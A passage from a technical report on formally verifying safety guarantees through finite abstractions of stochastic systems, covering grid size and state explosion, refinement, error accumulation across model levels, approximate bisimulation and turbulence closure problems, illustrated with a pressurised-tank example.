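Smaller cells give tighter bounds, and for some methods there is a formula for how much tighter. Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, use one representative point for each cell and add an allowance for error afterwards. Their model is an approximate abstraction, meaning that its predictions may be too high or too low but only by a stated amount. If the cells fit the safe region exactly, the computed probability of staying safe differs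 from the true one by at most

*N* *κ* *δ*,

where *N* is the number of steps, *δ* is the diameter of the largest cell, and *κ* measures how sharply the transition probabilities change from one state to the next. Halving the diameter of the cells halves the error bound.

Halving the width of the cells doubles their number if there is one variable, and multiplies it by 2⁷ = 128 if there are seven. With seven variables, a bound ten times tighter needs ten million times as many cells. Engineers call this growth state explosion. A hundred cells per axis in ten dimensions makes 10²⁰ cells, and storing one 8-byte number for each would take 800 million terabytes. A full interval table would need even more storage, because it has a range for every pair of cells.

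Soudjani and colleagues calculated how large a model would have to be to keep the error to at most 0.2 over ten steps of a simple linear system. In four dimensions, a uniform grid would need about 290,000 cells per axis and 4.8 × 10⁴³ stored probabilities. They reduced this to 8,500 cells per axis and 1.8 × 10¹² probabilities by exploiting the fact that each variable depends directly on only a few others and has its own independent noise. But an error of 0.2 would be far too large for the original tank, whose limit was 1 in 100,000. Since the bound is proportional to the cell diameter, an error that small would require cells 20,000 times narrower.

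Later researchers have also used independent noise to shrink the tables. Mathiesen and colleagues store ranges for each variable separately instead of for every pair of cells. They analyzed a linear system with seven variables and 2,097,152 cells, and guaranteed a probability of safety above 0.95. Their table took up 2.3 gigabytes, while the full one would have needed about 70 terabytes. This grid is one of the largest in recent work, but it has only eight cells per axis.

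Their results for a building's climate control were much weaker. With four variables and 1,225 cells, the guaranteed probability of safety averaged only 0.26, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds averaged 0.73. Bounds that wide are close to vacuous, though finer cells narrowed the gap.

In November 2026 Nazeri and colleagues handled a four-dimensional system with a method that needs only samples of how the system moves, not its equations. Their example was a robot on a flat surface, with 30 cells per axis, or 810,000 in total. The earlier method ran out of memory. With 1,000 samples for every combination of cell and action, they could guarantee a 50 per cent chance that the robot reaches its goal, and with 25,000 they could guarantee 87 per cent, both with 95 per cent confidence. The robot has nine actions, so the better result requires about 180 billion samples, which a simulator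 can produce but a physical robot can't.

Another option is to build abstractions of the parts of a system and combine them. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies this to a ten-room building and gives a guarantee about the mean temperature. The approach saved computing time only for large systems or for high-dimensional ones with fine cells. Some methods avoid a grid, for example by planning in a simple model and bounding how far the real system can stray from the plan.

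It is unclear how far better methods can reduce the size of finite abstractions. According to *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025), researchers have long agreed that these abstractions scale badly, but no one had proved results about how large they must be for a given accuracy.

None of these savings would be enough for the lowest link in the tank's world model, which connects the molecules to the gas. The gas model has three variables, so an engineer can divide its states into cells and link them to the plant table. But the molecular state has nearly 10²⁷ variables, and dividing each axis into just two cells would produce a total number of cells more than 10²⁶ digits long. This link therefore needs a proof that doesn't require listing the states.

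### Splitting cells only where a proof fails

A uniform grid wastes most of its cells if the system is in danger only in a few places. Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse grid and adds detail where the proof fails. The verifier searches the coarse model for a path to harm, called a counterexample. If it finds one, a program checks whether the detailed system could follow the same path. If so, the controller needs to change. If not, the counterexample is spurious and arose only because the coarse model lumped different states together. The program then splits the cells responsible, and the verifier tries again.

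In the toy tank, the suspicious route from "normal" through "high" to "over limit" relies on pressures just under 8 and just under 10 bar, so an engineer might split "normal" at 6 bar and "high" at 9. From the new cell between 2 and 6 bar, the tank can jump to the lower half of "high" with probability at most 0.2, and it can't reach the upper half in one step. With five cells instead of three, the bound on the risk starting at 5 bar falls from 16 per cent to 6.4 per cent. This removes about two thirds of the excess over the true value, though the bound is still nearly four times that value.

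Bacci and Parker use a simpler version that doesn't test individual counterexamples. Their program splits starting regions whose failure bound is too high and rebuilds that part of the table. After 50 rounds on the pendulum, the table grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000, and the program found new safe regions.

Another way to save cells is to use several grids of different coarseness. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) doubles both the cell width and the time step from each grid to the next. The program uses the coarsest grid that works in each place, and computes the entries of finer grids only where it needs them. In one example, a point moves in circles among obstacles. Large cells cover almost the whole area, with small ones around the obstacles and at the edge of the safe region. The program ran twice as fast on this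 example as an earlier version. In a test on a circuit that converts one voltage to another, adding grids helped only up to seven, because the extra grids beyond that were too coarse to yield any controller.

Each grid is built directly from the detailed system and not from another grid, although together they look like a layered world model. The program is safe because each grid is sound for the detailed system, even though a coarse grid is not necessarily sound for a finer one. A world model that runs from molecules through fluids to a plant can't work this way, because nobody can compute the plant's table directly from the molecules.

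It can be hard to tell which cells to split when the specification concerns a probability, because the counterexample is usually a large collection of unlikely paths whose combined probability is too high, rather than a single path to harm. Refinement may also never finish. A controller that is safe by a very narrow margin may need ever smaller cells, and Hsu and colleagues concede that such methods can miss a safe controller that exists. If a system operates close to its limits everywhere, refinement produces a fine grid everywhere and loses the savings of a coarse model.

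Some of the slack comes from bounding each cell's probability separately, rather than from the size of the cells. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with six cells, in which a disturbance falls into each of five equal slices with probability 1/5. Whenever it falls in the top slice, the system lands in cell 5 or cell 6, so the two together must have a probability of at least 1/5. But the system might land in either one, so the lower bound for each is zero. The interval table therefore allows a distribution that gives both cells probability zero, which the real system can't produce. Gracia and Lahijanian remove this slack by also recording the probability of landing in a group of cells, and they prove that this gives tighter guarantees for the same grid.

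### Sound relative to which model?

Every guarantee in this section assumes something about the detailed system. Bacci and Parker assume they know the equations of the pendulum and the cart. Mathiesen and colleagues assume the noise is a mixture of bell curves. If real disturbances have more extreme values than such a mixture implies, the ranges in the table are too narrow and the theorem no longer covers the real system.

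Nazeri and colleagues use data instead of equations, but they still need to know in advance an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step of the system can stretch the distance between two states. They use this limit to extend each sample to the whole cell around it. If the assumed limit is too low, the ranges are again too narrow, and no finite set of samples can rule this out, because the system might change more sharply between samples.

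A careless calculation can also make the table unsound. Programs often can't find the exact minimum and maximum over a cell. The standard shortcut that Mathiesen and colleagues describe uses a number guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. IMPaCT, a competing tool in their comparison, uses Monte Carlo integration, which estimates a probability from random samples. An estimate can fall on the wrong side of the true value, so a proof that used it would need a further allowance for error.

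Dangers can also go undetected because of the time step. Hsu and colleagues point out that methods like theirs commonly guarantee safety only when the controller reads the state. If the tank's pressure rose above 10 bar and fell back between two readings, a table built from one-second steps would not register it. Ruling this out requires a separate limit on how fast the pressure can change.

Applying the transfer theorem to the tank still requires a large task, which is to bound the error in the gas model. The ordinary gas equations are not an over-approximation of the molecules, because they predict a single pressure and the molecules may produce a slightly different one. To make the link sound, someone would have to widen the prediction, say from 7.0 bar to a range of 6.7 to 7.3 bar, and prove that the pressure the molecules produce stays within that range except with some small stated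 probability. The plant table could then allow for the whole range. Dividing the gas model into cells, even very small ones, doesn't show whether a margin of 0.3 bar is wide enough.

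## How do errors add up across levels and over time?

Most scientific models, including the ordinary gas equations, are not sound abstractions, because their predictions can err in either direction. Basing a guarantee on such a model requires working out how a small error at one level, in one step, affects the final prediction. The arithmetic is simple, but the conditions it relies on determine whether the final bound is useful.

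### From one level to the next

Suppose that three descriptions of the tank predict its pressure one second from now. The molecules give *a*, the gas model gives *b*, and a simplified gas model gives *c*. By the triangle inequality,

|*a* − *c*| ≤ |*a* − *b*| + |*b* − *c*|.

If the gas model is within 0.1 bar of the molecules, and the simplified model is within 0.2 bar of the gas model, then the simplified model is within 0.3 bar of the molecules. Each further level adds its own error.

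This works only if both errors are in the same quantity. If the gas model's error is 3 kelvin, it has to be converted to a pressure. In a closed tank the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature, so at 6 bar and 300 kelvin the error comes to 0.06 bar. Some other conversions are impossible. For example, a bound on the error in the average pressure doesn't bound the pressure at one weld.

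The upper level must also not magnify the errors it receives. If it takes the lower level's output as input and multiplies differences in that input by up to *K*, the total error can reach *e*₂ + *K* *e*₁ instead of *e*₂ + *e*₁. With three levels, each with an error of 0.01, and *K* = 10 at both links, the total can reach 0.01 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.11. Almost all of this comes from the lowest level, so that level would have to be far more accurate than the others.

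Some links have no finite *K*. If the plant model classes 7.99 bar as "normal" and 8.01 bar as "high", a tiny error can change the state and make the controller act differently. Engineers can avoid this by allowing both states near the boundary, or by comparing the probabilities of the states.

### When the error is a probability

Total variation distance, the usual measure for comparing probabilities, is the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event. Suppose the model's distribution over the next state is within *ε* of the true one in this distance, from every state. Let *v*ₖ(*x*) be the true probability of harm within *k* steps from state *x*, and *u*ₖ(*x*) the model's. The claim is that these two probabilities differ by at most *kε*.

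For *k* = 0 they are equal. If the claim holds for *k* steps, the error over *k* + 1 steps has two parts. After the true system's first step, the model's estimate of the remaining risk is off by at most *kε*. The model's probabilities for the new states are also slightly wrong, which changes the average of *u*ₖ by at most *ε* because *u*ₖ lies between 0 and 1. The total is at most (*k* + 1)*ε*, so after *n* steps the error is at most *nε*.

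Running the model and the real system side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible, gives a slightly better bound. If they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − *ε*. They therefore agree for all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, and the error is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.001, this gives 0.095 after 100 steps, against 0.1 from the simple sum. After 1,000 steps it gives 0.63, while the simple sum gives 1, which rules nothing out.

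The rule from Dalrymple and colleagues has the same form, but multiplying the factors together is justified only if, at every step, the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* given that it has been right so far. If only the overall chance of error at each step is known to be at most *ε*, the safe figure is 1 − *nε*, which is almost the same as the product when *nε* is small.

The kind of mistake *ε* describes matters more. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an impurity in the nitrogen reacts with the tank wall. The model is either wrong from the start or right throughout, so this doubt lowers the guaranteed probability of safety by 1 per cent whether the plant runs for a minute or a year. Entering it as 1 per cent per second would reduce that probability to 0.99³⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, for an hour of running.

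In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) prove a version of the rule for an agent that learns by trial and error. Their program, SPICE, learns a model of the environment and replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps. The theorem assumes that for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried, the probability that the model's prediction misses by more than a fixed tolerance is less than *ε*. The agent is then safe after *i* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁱ. The theorem also assumes that a safe sequence of actions always exists, and that the simplified model SPICE uses for its calculations covers everything the learned model predicts.

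### When the error is a distance

Probabilities only ever add up, but errors in a quantity such as pressure can grow or fade. Let *e*ₖ be the largest possible gap between the real state and the predicted one after *k* steps. In the next step the system stretches the existing gap by at most its Lipschitz constant *L*, and the model adds a new error of at most *δ*:

*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₖ + *δ*.

If the two start together, then after *n* steps

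*e*ₙ ≤ *δ*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *δ*(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

For *L* = 1 the sum is simply *nδ*. With *δ* = 0.001, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.5 × 10³⁹ |

The error bounds for the three systems are similar after ten steps, but after 100 steps one is 138 and another is 0.01. When *L* is below 1, the system is a contraction, so earlier errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total error never exceeds *δ*/(1 − *L*), which is 0.01 in this example.

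A more accurate model helps little when the system stretches distances. With *L* = 1.1 and *δ* = 0.001, the error bound stays below 1 for 48 steps, and a model ten times as accurate extends this to only 72. For a contraction, the same improvement makes the bound ten times smaller for all time. In most cases, therefore, whether errors can be bounded well enough depends on whether the system is a contraction. The toy tank with the erratic pressure, for example, halves the gap between two pressures at every step, so a model that is off by up to 0.1 bar per step is never off by more than 0.2 bar in total.

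Friction and heat loss often produce contraction, whereas chaotic systems widen small gaps. A controller can also produce contraction. If a system multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, and a controller subtracts 0.3 times the measured state, *L* falls from 1.1 to 0.8.

The constant can come from the model instead of the real system, because the same derivation works with the two swapped. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) shows that a learned model's Lipschitz constant plays a central part in its error over many steps. Using the model's constant is convenient because a model is easier to inspect than the world. But choosing a model that contracts isn't enough to get a good long-run bound. If the real system stretches every gap by a factor of 1.1 and the model shrinks every gap to 0.9 of its size, their one-step predictions can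 agree to within *δ* only in a region at most 10*δ* across, so a larger region requires a larger *δ*.

Even with *L* = 1, the sum can use up a safety margin quickly. Anderson and colleagues describe a car travelling at 0.9 under a speed limit of 1, with an unknown disturbance of up to 0.01 in each step. To be certain of obeying the limit, the controller must plan as if the car were at 0.91 after one step and 0.92 after two, even if it doesn't accelerate. After ten steps the margin is gone, so a longer plan has to include braking.

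The same thing happened in their experiments. On several of the ten test tasks, looking further ahead caused more safety violations, because errors built up until no plan met the constraints and a crude backup controller took over. Looking only one step ahead also worked badly, since the agent could reach a state with no safe action left. They settled on looking five steps ahead.

### Approximate bisimulation

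Control engineers have a way to build the growth of errors into the comparison of two models, so that a single number covers the whole run. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, call two systems approximately bisimilar with precision *d* if someone can pair their states so that two conditions hold:

- The observable outputs of paired states differ by at most *d*.
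- Whenever either system makes a move, the other has a move that leads to another pair.

Every starting state must also have a partner. Approximate simulation requires only one system to match the other's moves. This is enough for safety if the coarse system can match every move of the detailed one, because the detailed system then stays within *d* of a possible run of the coarse system. If everything the coarse system can reach is more than *d* away from the unsafe region, the detailed system is safe.

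Precisions add along a chain of abstractions. If the plant model simulates the gas model with precision 0.2, and the gas model simulates the molecules with precision 0.1, then the plant model simulates the molecules with precision 0.3. Girard and Pappas also prove that connecting the approximations of two components gives an approximation of the connected system, provided the components run in step.

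Girard and Pappas tested the method on a 100-variable system that is unstable in six directions and stable in the other 94. A six-variable model that kept only the unstable directions was too coarse to prove safety, although the system was safe. A ten-variable model that also kept the four slowest-settling directions succeeded. The check took about 4 seconds, compared with 51 for the full system. The error stayed bounded because the 90 dropped directions were all stable. They add that a system with a larger safety margin would tolerate a coarser model.

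Contraction also lets a designer choose the model's precision in advance. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) prove that if any two paths of a system under the same inputs draw together, the system has a grid model of any desired precision *d*, and the model is finite if the state space is bounded. A grid model has precision *d* if what remains of an old error *d* after one time step, plus the new errors from rounding the state and the inputs, is at most *d*.

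Their example is a pendulum with friction and a precision of 0.25, in radians for the angle. With a time step of two seconds, an old error of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.024. Rounding the state adds 0.2 and rounding the inputs adds 0.024, so the total is just under 0.25. The model needs only 25 states. The time step must be long because their bound allows gaps to grow by up to a factor of about 6 before they shrink. With a half-second step, the condition cannot hold for any grid. A Lipschitz constant above 1 for a short step therefore doesn't rule out contraction over a longer one.

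Pola and colleagues give a counterexample using an unstable system, in which a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size. The quantity has more possible starting values than any list of coarse states has entries, so two different values must share a coarse state. The gap between them grows without limit, and eventually no single output can be within *d* of both. Such a system therefore has no grid model with a fixed precision for all time, however fine the grid. A model for a limited time is still possible, but a longer time requires finer cells.

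### Distance and probability together

We can rarely be certain that a random system's output will stay within a distance *d* of its coarse model's output. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016) therefore uses both a distance *d* and a probability *ε*. Paired states have outputs within *d* of each other, and after each step the new states again form a pair with probability at least 1 − *ε*. To transfer a safety proof over *n* steps, the engineer shrinks the safe region by *d* on every side, computes the probability that the coarse model stays inside it, and subtracts about *nε*. When two abstractions are chained, their values of *d* add, and so do their values of *ε*.

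A larger *d* allows a smaller *ε*, because the pair is less likely to separate. In their first example, a building with two heated zones, Haesaert and colleagues chose *d* = 0.16 degrees and *ε* = 0.073. Over 200 steps, the theory allows about 15 separations on average. A simulated run had four, and the controller restarted the comparison after each one. Without those restarts, the guarantee would have been vacuous, because the guaranteed probability of completing all 200 steps without a separation is only 0.927²⁰⁰, or about 3 in ten million.

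Their second example has a more realistic model of an office, with five variables. The specification was that the air temperature stays within 0.5 degrees of its target for 30 minutes, in six steps. They reduced the model to two variables and proved that the controller succeeds with probability at least 0.684. In 100,000 simulations of the full model, it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. The proof therefore allows a failure probability of 31.6 per cent, some 300 times the observed rate. The excess has three sources:

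- Shrinking the safe band from 0.5 to about 0.3 degrees made the coarse model fail 15.9 per cent of the time by its own calculation.
- The grid of 26 million points added 9.8 percentage points.
- The chance that the two models separate added 5.9.

Half of the bound comes from counting the full distance error at every moment, as if the real temperature were always on the worse side of the prediction.

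### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect rewards, call the same arithmetic the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma bounds the error that comes from using an imperfect model to compute a policy's value, which is its expected total reward. A reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is slightly below 1, so the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead.

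If the reward in each step lies between 0 and 1, the model misstates it by at most *ρ*, and its transition probabilities are off by at most *ε* in total variation, then the error in value is at most

*ρ*/(1 − *γ*) + *γε*/(1 − *γ*)².

The second term grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can happen at any step, and each one can spoil all the rewards that follow. With *γ* = 0.99, *ε* = 0.001 and no error in the rewards, the total error can reach 9.9 out of a maximum value of 100. A safety specification gives the whole run one score between 0 and 1, so the bound loses one factor of the horizon and becomes similar to *nε*. According to the survey, some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time inside a learned model because errors compound in this way.

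*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the lemma with a bound that grows sublinearly with the transition error *ε*, much as 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ grows more slowly than *nε*. The new bound is tight, including its constants, so improving on it requires knowing more about the system than *ε* and the horizon.

The usual extra assumption is contraction, meaning that gaps between states shrink at each step. For deterministic systems, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the error in value if *γL*(1 + *L*_π) is below 1, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the system and *L*_π that of the policy. A policy with a large *L*_π makes this condition harder to meet, because it can respond to a small error in the state with a very different action. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar condition. In both, the discount *γ* relaxes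 the requirement, so with *γ* = 0.9, gaps can grow by up to 11 per cent per step. Discounting doesn't help with a safety specification, since a tank that bursts in the last minute of the hour is as bad as one that bursts in the first.

Learned models often go wrong over long runs even though the lemma's bound looks fairly mild. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the cause is usually the one-step error, not its accumulation. The lemma needs a small total variation distance, but many models predict a single next state and are trained to minimise its distance from the real one. Suppose the next pressure is equally likely to be anywhere from 6.9 to 7.1 bar and the model always predicts exactly 7. The prediction is never off by more than 0.1 bar, but the event "exactly 7 bar" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality.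 The total variation distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, and the lemma gives no useful bound.

Models that learn a whole distribution can do better. Training makes the relative entropy *D* between the true and learned distributions small if there is enough data and the model can represent the true distribution. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the total variation distance between them is at most √(*D*/2), with *D* in nats.

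### The tank's error budget

Spread over an hour of one-second steps, the original tank's limit of 1 in 100,000 leaves

10⁻⁵ / 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹

per step for everything that can go wrong at all levels together. The plant table's own jumps into "over limit" use up all but 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ of this, which the link from molecules to gas and the link from gas to plant have to share. If they split it equally, each may fail in about one second in 80 years.

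Guaranteeing a total variation distance of even 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ with Pinsker's inequality would require an extremely accurate model, with relative entropy below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ nats per step. Shorter time steps reduce the allowed error further. If the gas model advances in millisecond steps and its errors simply add, the total variation distance can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per step.

Part of this is needlessly strict. The derivation of *nε* counts the full *ε* for every mistake, as though each one turned a safe state into a burst tank. But the tank proof uses only the table's upper bound on the probability of jumping into "over limit". That bound is the same from every other state, so confusing "low" with "normal" doesn't invalidate the proof. Only the probability of a jump into "over limit" has to be accurate to within a billionth.

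Independent safeguards can raise the error budget much more. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*². Suppose the tank has a relief valve that sticks one time in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. A burst then requires both a model error and a stuck valve, so the budget per step rises a thousandfold to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. This gain disappears if both failures share a cause, such as an impurity that heats the gas and corrodes the valve.

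For distances, independence replaces *n* by roughly its square root. If the predicted pressure gains an error of up to 0.001 bar each second and *L* = 1, the total error after an hour could reach 3.6 bar, which is more than the tank's margin. If the errors are independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a one-in-a-million chance that the total exceeds about 0.33 bar. However, errors from coarse-graining often have the same sign every time. For example, a gas model that underestimates the heat from the inlet does so every second, so its total error may well approach the worst case.

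Contraction with *L* = 0.9 keeps the same drift within 0.01 bar, even if every error has the same sign. It doesn't reduce the sum of probabilities, though, because a burst tank does not recover and each second's chance of bursting adds to the total. An engineer therefore does better to allow for model error with a pressure margin than with part of the probability budget. If someone can prove that the gas model is never off by more than 0.001 bar per second, the controller can treat 9.99 bar as the limit, and that link uses none of the 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ budget. If the proof holds only with high probability, the full chance that it fails in a given second must be subtracted from that budget.

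## Why do coarse variables fail to determine their own future?

Every calculation of how errors grow starts from a bound on the error in a single step. That bound is hard to supply because a coarse state usually doesn't determine the next one. Suppose two tanks both hold nitrogen at 6 bar and 300 kelvin, but one has a hot steel wall and the other a cold one. A minute later the gas in the first tank is warmer, but a model that records only the state of the gas would make the same prediction for both. Scientists call this the closure problem. The exact equations for the coarse variables contain quantities that those variables don't determine, and a closure is an assumption that specifies them.

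### Memory and noise

A simple version of the tank shows what happens to the omitted detail. Let *x* be the temperature of the gas and *y* that of the wall, both in degrees above the surroundings, with time in minutes. Suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *y* and d*y*/d*t* = *x* − 2*y*,

so that gas and wall exchange heat, and the wall also loses heat to the outside. A modeller who wants an equation for the gas alone can solve the second equation for *y* and substitute the result into the first:

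d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2(*t*−*s*)) *x*(*s*) d*s* + e^(−2*t*) *y*(0).

The equation no longer contains the wall's temperature at later times, but the wall still affects the gas in two ways. The integral is a memory term. If the gas was hot a moment ago, it warmed the wall, which is now returning some of the heat. The weight of each past moment falls by a factor of about 7 per minute. The last term comes from the wall's starting temperature. Someone who observes only the gas doesn't know that temperature and has to treat its effect as noise.

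*A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016) carries out the same elimination for larger linear systems. If the memory fades quickly and simply, we can approximate the whole integral using its most recent contribution and a good estimate of the memory's length.

The Mori–Zwanzig equation extends the idea to nonlinear systems. For a coarse variable *X*, Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, state it as

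d*X*ₜ/d*t* = exp(*t*𝓛) 𝒫𝓛*X* + ∫₀ᵗ exp(*s*𝓛) 𝒫𝓛 exp((*t*−*s*)𝒬𝓛) 𝒬𝓛*X* d*s* + exp(*t*𝒬𝓛) 𝒬𝓛*X*.

Here 𝓛 turns any quantity into its rate of change under the detailed laws, and exp(*t*𝓛) carries a quantity forward by a time *t*. The operator 𝒫 replaces a quantity with the best estimate of it from the coarse variables, and 𝒬 = 1 − 𝒫 keeps whatever that estimate misses. The three terms on the right are:

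- the drift, which is the best estimate of the rate of change from the present coarse state
- the memory, which is the effect of earlier coarse states that has passed through the unseen detail and come back
- the fluctuating force, which depends on the unseen detail at the start.

The equation is exact, but it is not yet a coarse model. Widder and Schilling point out that computing the fluctuating force requires full knowledge of the detailed starting state. Modellers therefore usually replace the force with Gaussian noise that has the right correlations. For the simplest version of the equation, which is linear in *X*, this adds nothing if *X* is also Gaussian, because drawing whole histories of *X* directly from a Gaussian distribution with the measured correlations gives the same result. In that case the simulation only returns the statistics the modeller put in, so it can't predict how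 the system will behave under new conditions.

The mathematics is also incomplete. The equation has a full proof under mild conditions if 𝒫 may use only multiples of *X*. Nonlinear models require 𝒫 to use any function of *X*, and then it is generally unclear whether exp(*t*𝒬𝓛) is well defined. Widder (2026), in *Mori-Zwanzig formalism*, proved that the equation for the unseen detail has solutions in a weak sense for a large class of systems, including some with friction. It is still unknown whether each starting state has only one such solution. A machine-checked chain of models therefore can't cite the general equation as a theorem.

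A closure replaces the memory and the fluctuating force with a term that depends only on the coarse variables, usually on their present values. Brolly (2026) explains in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* that a function of the present coarse state can't be exactly right, because many unseen states are compatible with one coarse state and each sends it along a different path. The error can still be provably small in special cases, mainly when the unseen variables settle much faster than the coarse ones change.

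### The unknown stresses in a turbulent flow

Suppose the wind blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half. Its mean speed is 10, and the mean of its squared speed is 104. A steady wind of 10 has the same mean speed, but its mean square is 100. The momentum that a fluid carries depends on products of velocities, so the equation for the mean flow contains the extra 4, which can't be calculated from the mean speed alone.

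These extra terms form the Reynolds stress, *R*ᵢⱼ = ⟨*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ⟩, where *u* is the fluctuation around the mean velocity and the brackets denote an average. In three dimensions it has six unknown components at every point. An exact equation for the stress exists, but it contains averages of products of three velocities. The equation for those contains products of four, and so on without end.

Engineers mostly use two kinds of averaged simulation. Reynolds-averaged simulations average over all the turbulence, while large-eddy simulations average only over eddies too small for the grid. Both need a closure, and the most common type treats the unresolved eddies as extra friction:

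*τ*ᵢⱼ = −2*ν*ₜ*S*ᵢⱼ.

Here *τ*ᵢⱼ is the unknown stress (excluding the part that acts like pressure), *S*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which the resolved flow stretches and shears, and *ν*ₜ is the eddy viscosity. Smagorinsky's closure, a standard choice for large-eddy simulations, computes *ν*ₜ from the grid spacing and the local strain.

Whatever the choice of *ν*ₜ, this formula makes the stress line up with the strain of the mean flow, according to the *User Manual for the SU2 EQUiPS Module* (2020), which accompanies software for estimating the uncertainty of flow simulations. Under the formula, the resolved flow also loses energy to the small eddies at the rate 2*ν*ₜ*S*ᵢⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ, so if *ν*ₜ is never negative, energy never moves back to the resolved flow. In real turbulence it sometimes does, which is called backscatter. *Differentiable Hybrid Neural-CFD Modelling of Wall-Bounded Turbulence* (2026) reports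 clear backscatter in detailed reference data for flow along a wall, but none in simulations with three closures of this form.

Reynolds stress models instead solve an equation for each stress and apply a closure to the products of three velocities. They can represent more kinds of flow but tend to be less robust. A further approach expands the subgrid stress as a series in the grid spacing and keeps the first few terms. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, compared such series with eddy-viscosity closures for two-dimensional flows that resemble the atmosphere and ocean:

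| Closure | Correlation with the true stress pattern | Result in a running simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy viscosity | below 0.5 | stable, but too much damping and too few extremes |
| Series to second order | above 0.9 | unstable at every resolution tried |
| Series to fourth order | about 0.99 | stable if the grid captures over 80 per cent of the enstrophy |

The second-order series gets the pattern of the stress almost right but transfers no energy between large and small eddies, which is probably why simulations using it fail. The eddy-viscosity closures get the pattern largely wrong but remove energy, so simulations using them keep running. How accurately a closure predicts the stress is therefore a poor guide to how well a simulation using it will perform.

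Jakhar and colleagues found the fourth-order formula with a program that searched 930 candidate terms for a short combination that reproduced both the stress and the energy transfer. Someone could have derived it by hand decades ago, and it has no coefficients to tune. It captures only about 62 per cent of the true energy transfer. The terms it leaves out are of sixth order in the grid spacing, which describes how the error shrinks on finer grids but doesn't give a numerical limit on the error for any particular grid.

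### A closure and a bound for the same equation

The difference between a closure and a bound is easiest to see in an equation with a single variable,

d*x* = (*x* − *x*³) d*t* + d*W*,

where d*W* stands for small random kicks with variance d*t*. The first term pushes *x* towards either 1 or −1, and the kicks occasionally send it from one to the other. After a long time the system reaches a steady state, in which the probabilities no longer change. The task is to find E[*x*²], the average of *x*² in that state.

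Itô's rule, the chain rule for random processes, gives the average change of *x*² in a short time as (2E[*x*² − *x*⁴] + 1) d*t*. In the steady state this must be zero, so

E[*x*⁴] = E[*x*²] + 1/2.

This equation is exact, but it has two unknowns. Applying the rule to *x*⁴ gives E[*x*⁶] = E[*x*⁴] + (3/2)E[*x*²], which adds a third. Averages of powers like these are called moments, and every new equation contains a higher moment that the earlier equations don't determine.

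A Gaussian closure assumes that *x* has a bell-shaped distribution. Its mean is zero by symmetry, and for any such distribution E[*x*⁴] = 3E[*x*²]². With *m* for E[*x*²], the exact relation becomes 3*m*² = *m* + 1/2, so

*m* = (1 + √7)/6 ≈ 0.61.

The true steady-state density for this equation is proportional to exp(*x*² − *x*⁴/2), and integrating it numerically gives *m* ≈ 0.89. The closure's estimate is about a third too low, and nothing in the closure calculation reveals this. The error arises because the closure assumes a distribution with a single peak at 0, while the true one has peaks at 1 and −1.

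Gaussian closures do much better than in this example when the true distribution has one peak. Kuehn (2015), in *Moment Closure*, reviews closure methods from many sciences and finds that they have consistently proved efficient in comparisons with simulations and known solutions. But many of them have been difficult to justify rigorously.

An inequality can replace the assumption. The variance of *x*² can't be negative, so E[*x*⁴] ≥ E[*x*²]² for every distribution. The exact relation then gives *m*² ≤ *m* + 1/2, and therefore

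*m* ≤ (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37.

The closure gives a precise but wrong prediction. If a specification required *m* to be at most 0.7, a check based on the closure would pass the system even though it violates the requirement. A check based on the bound would avoid this error because the bound is true, but the bound is too loose to prove that *m* is at most 1.2, even though the system meets that limit.

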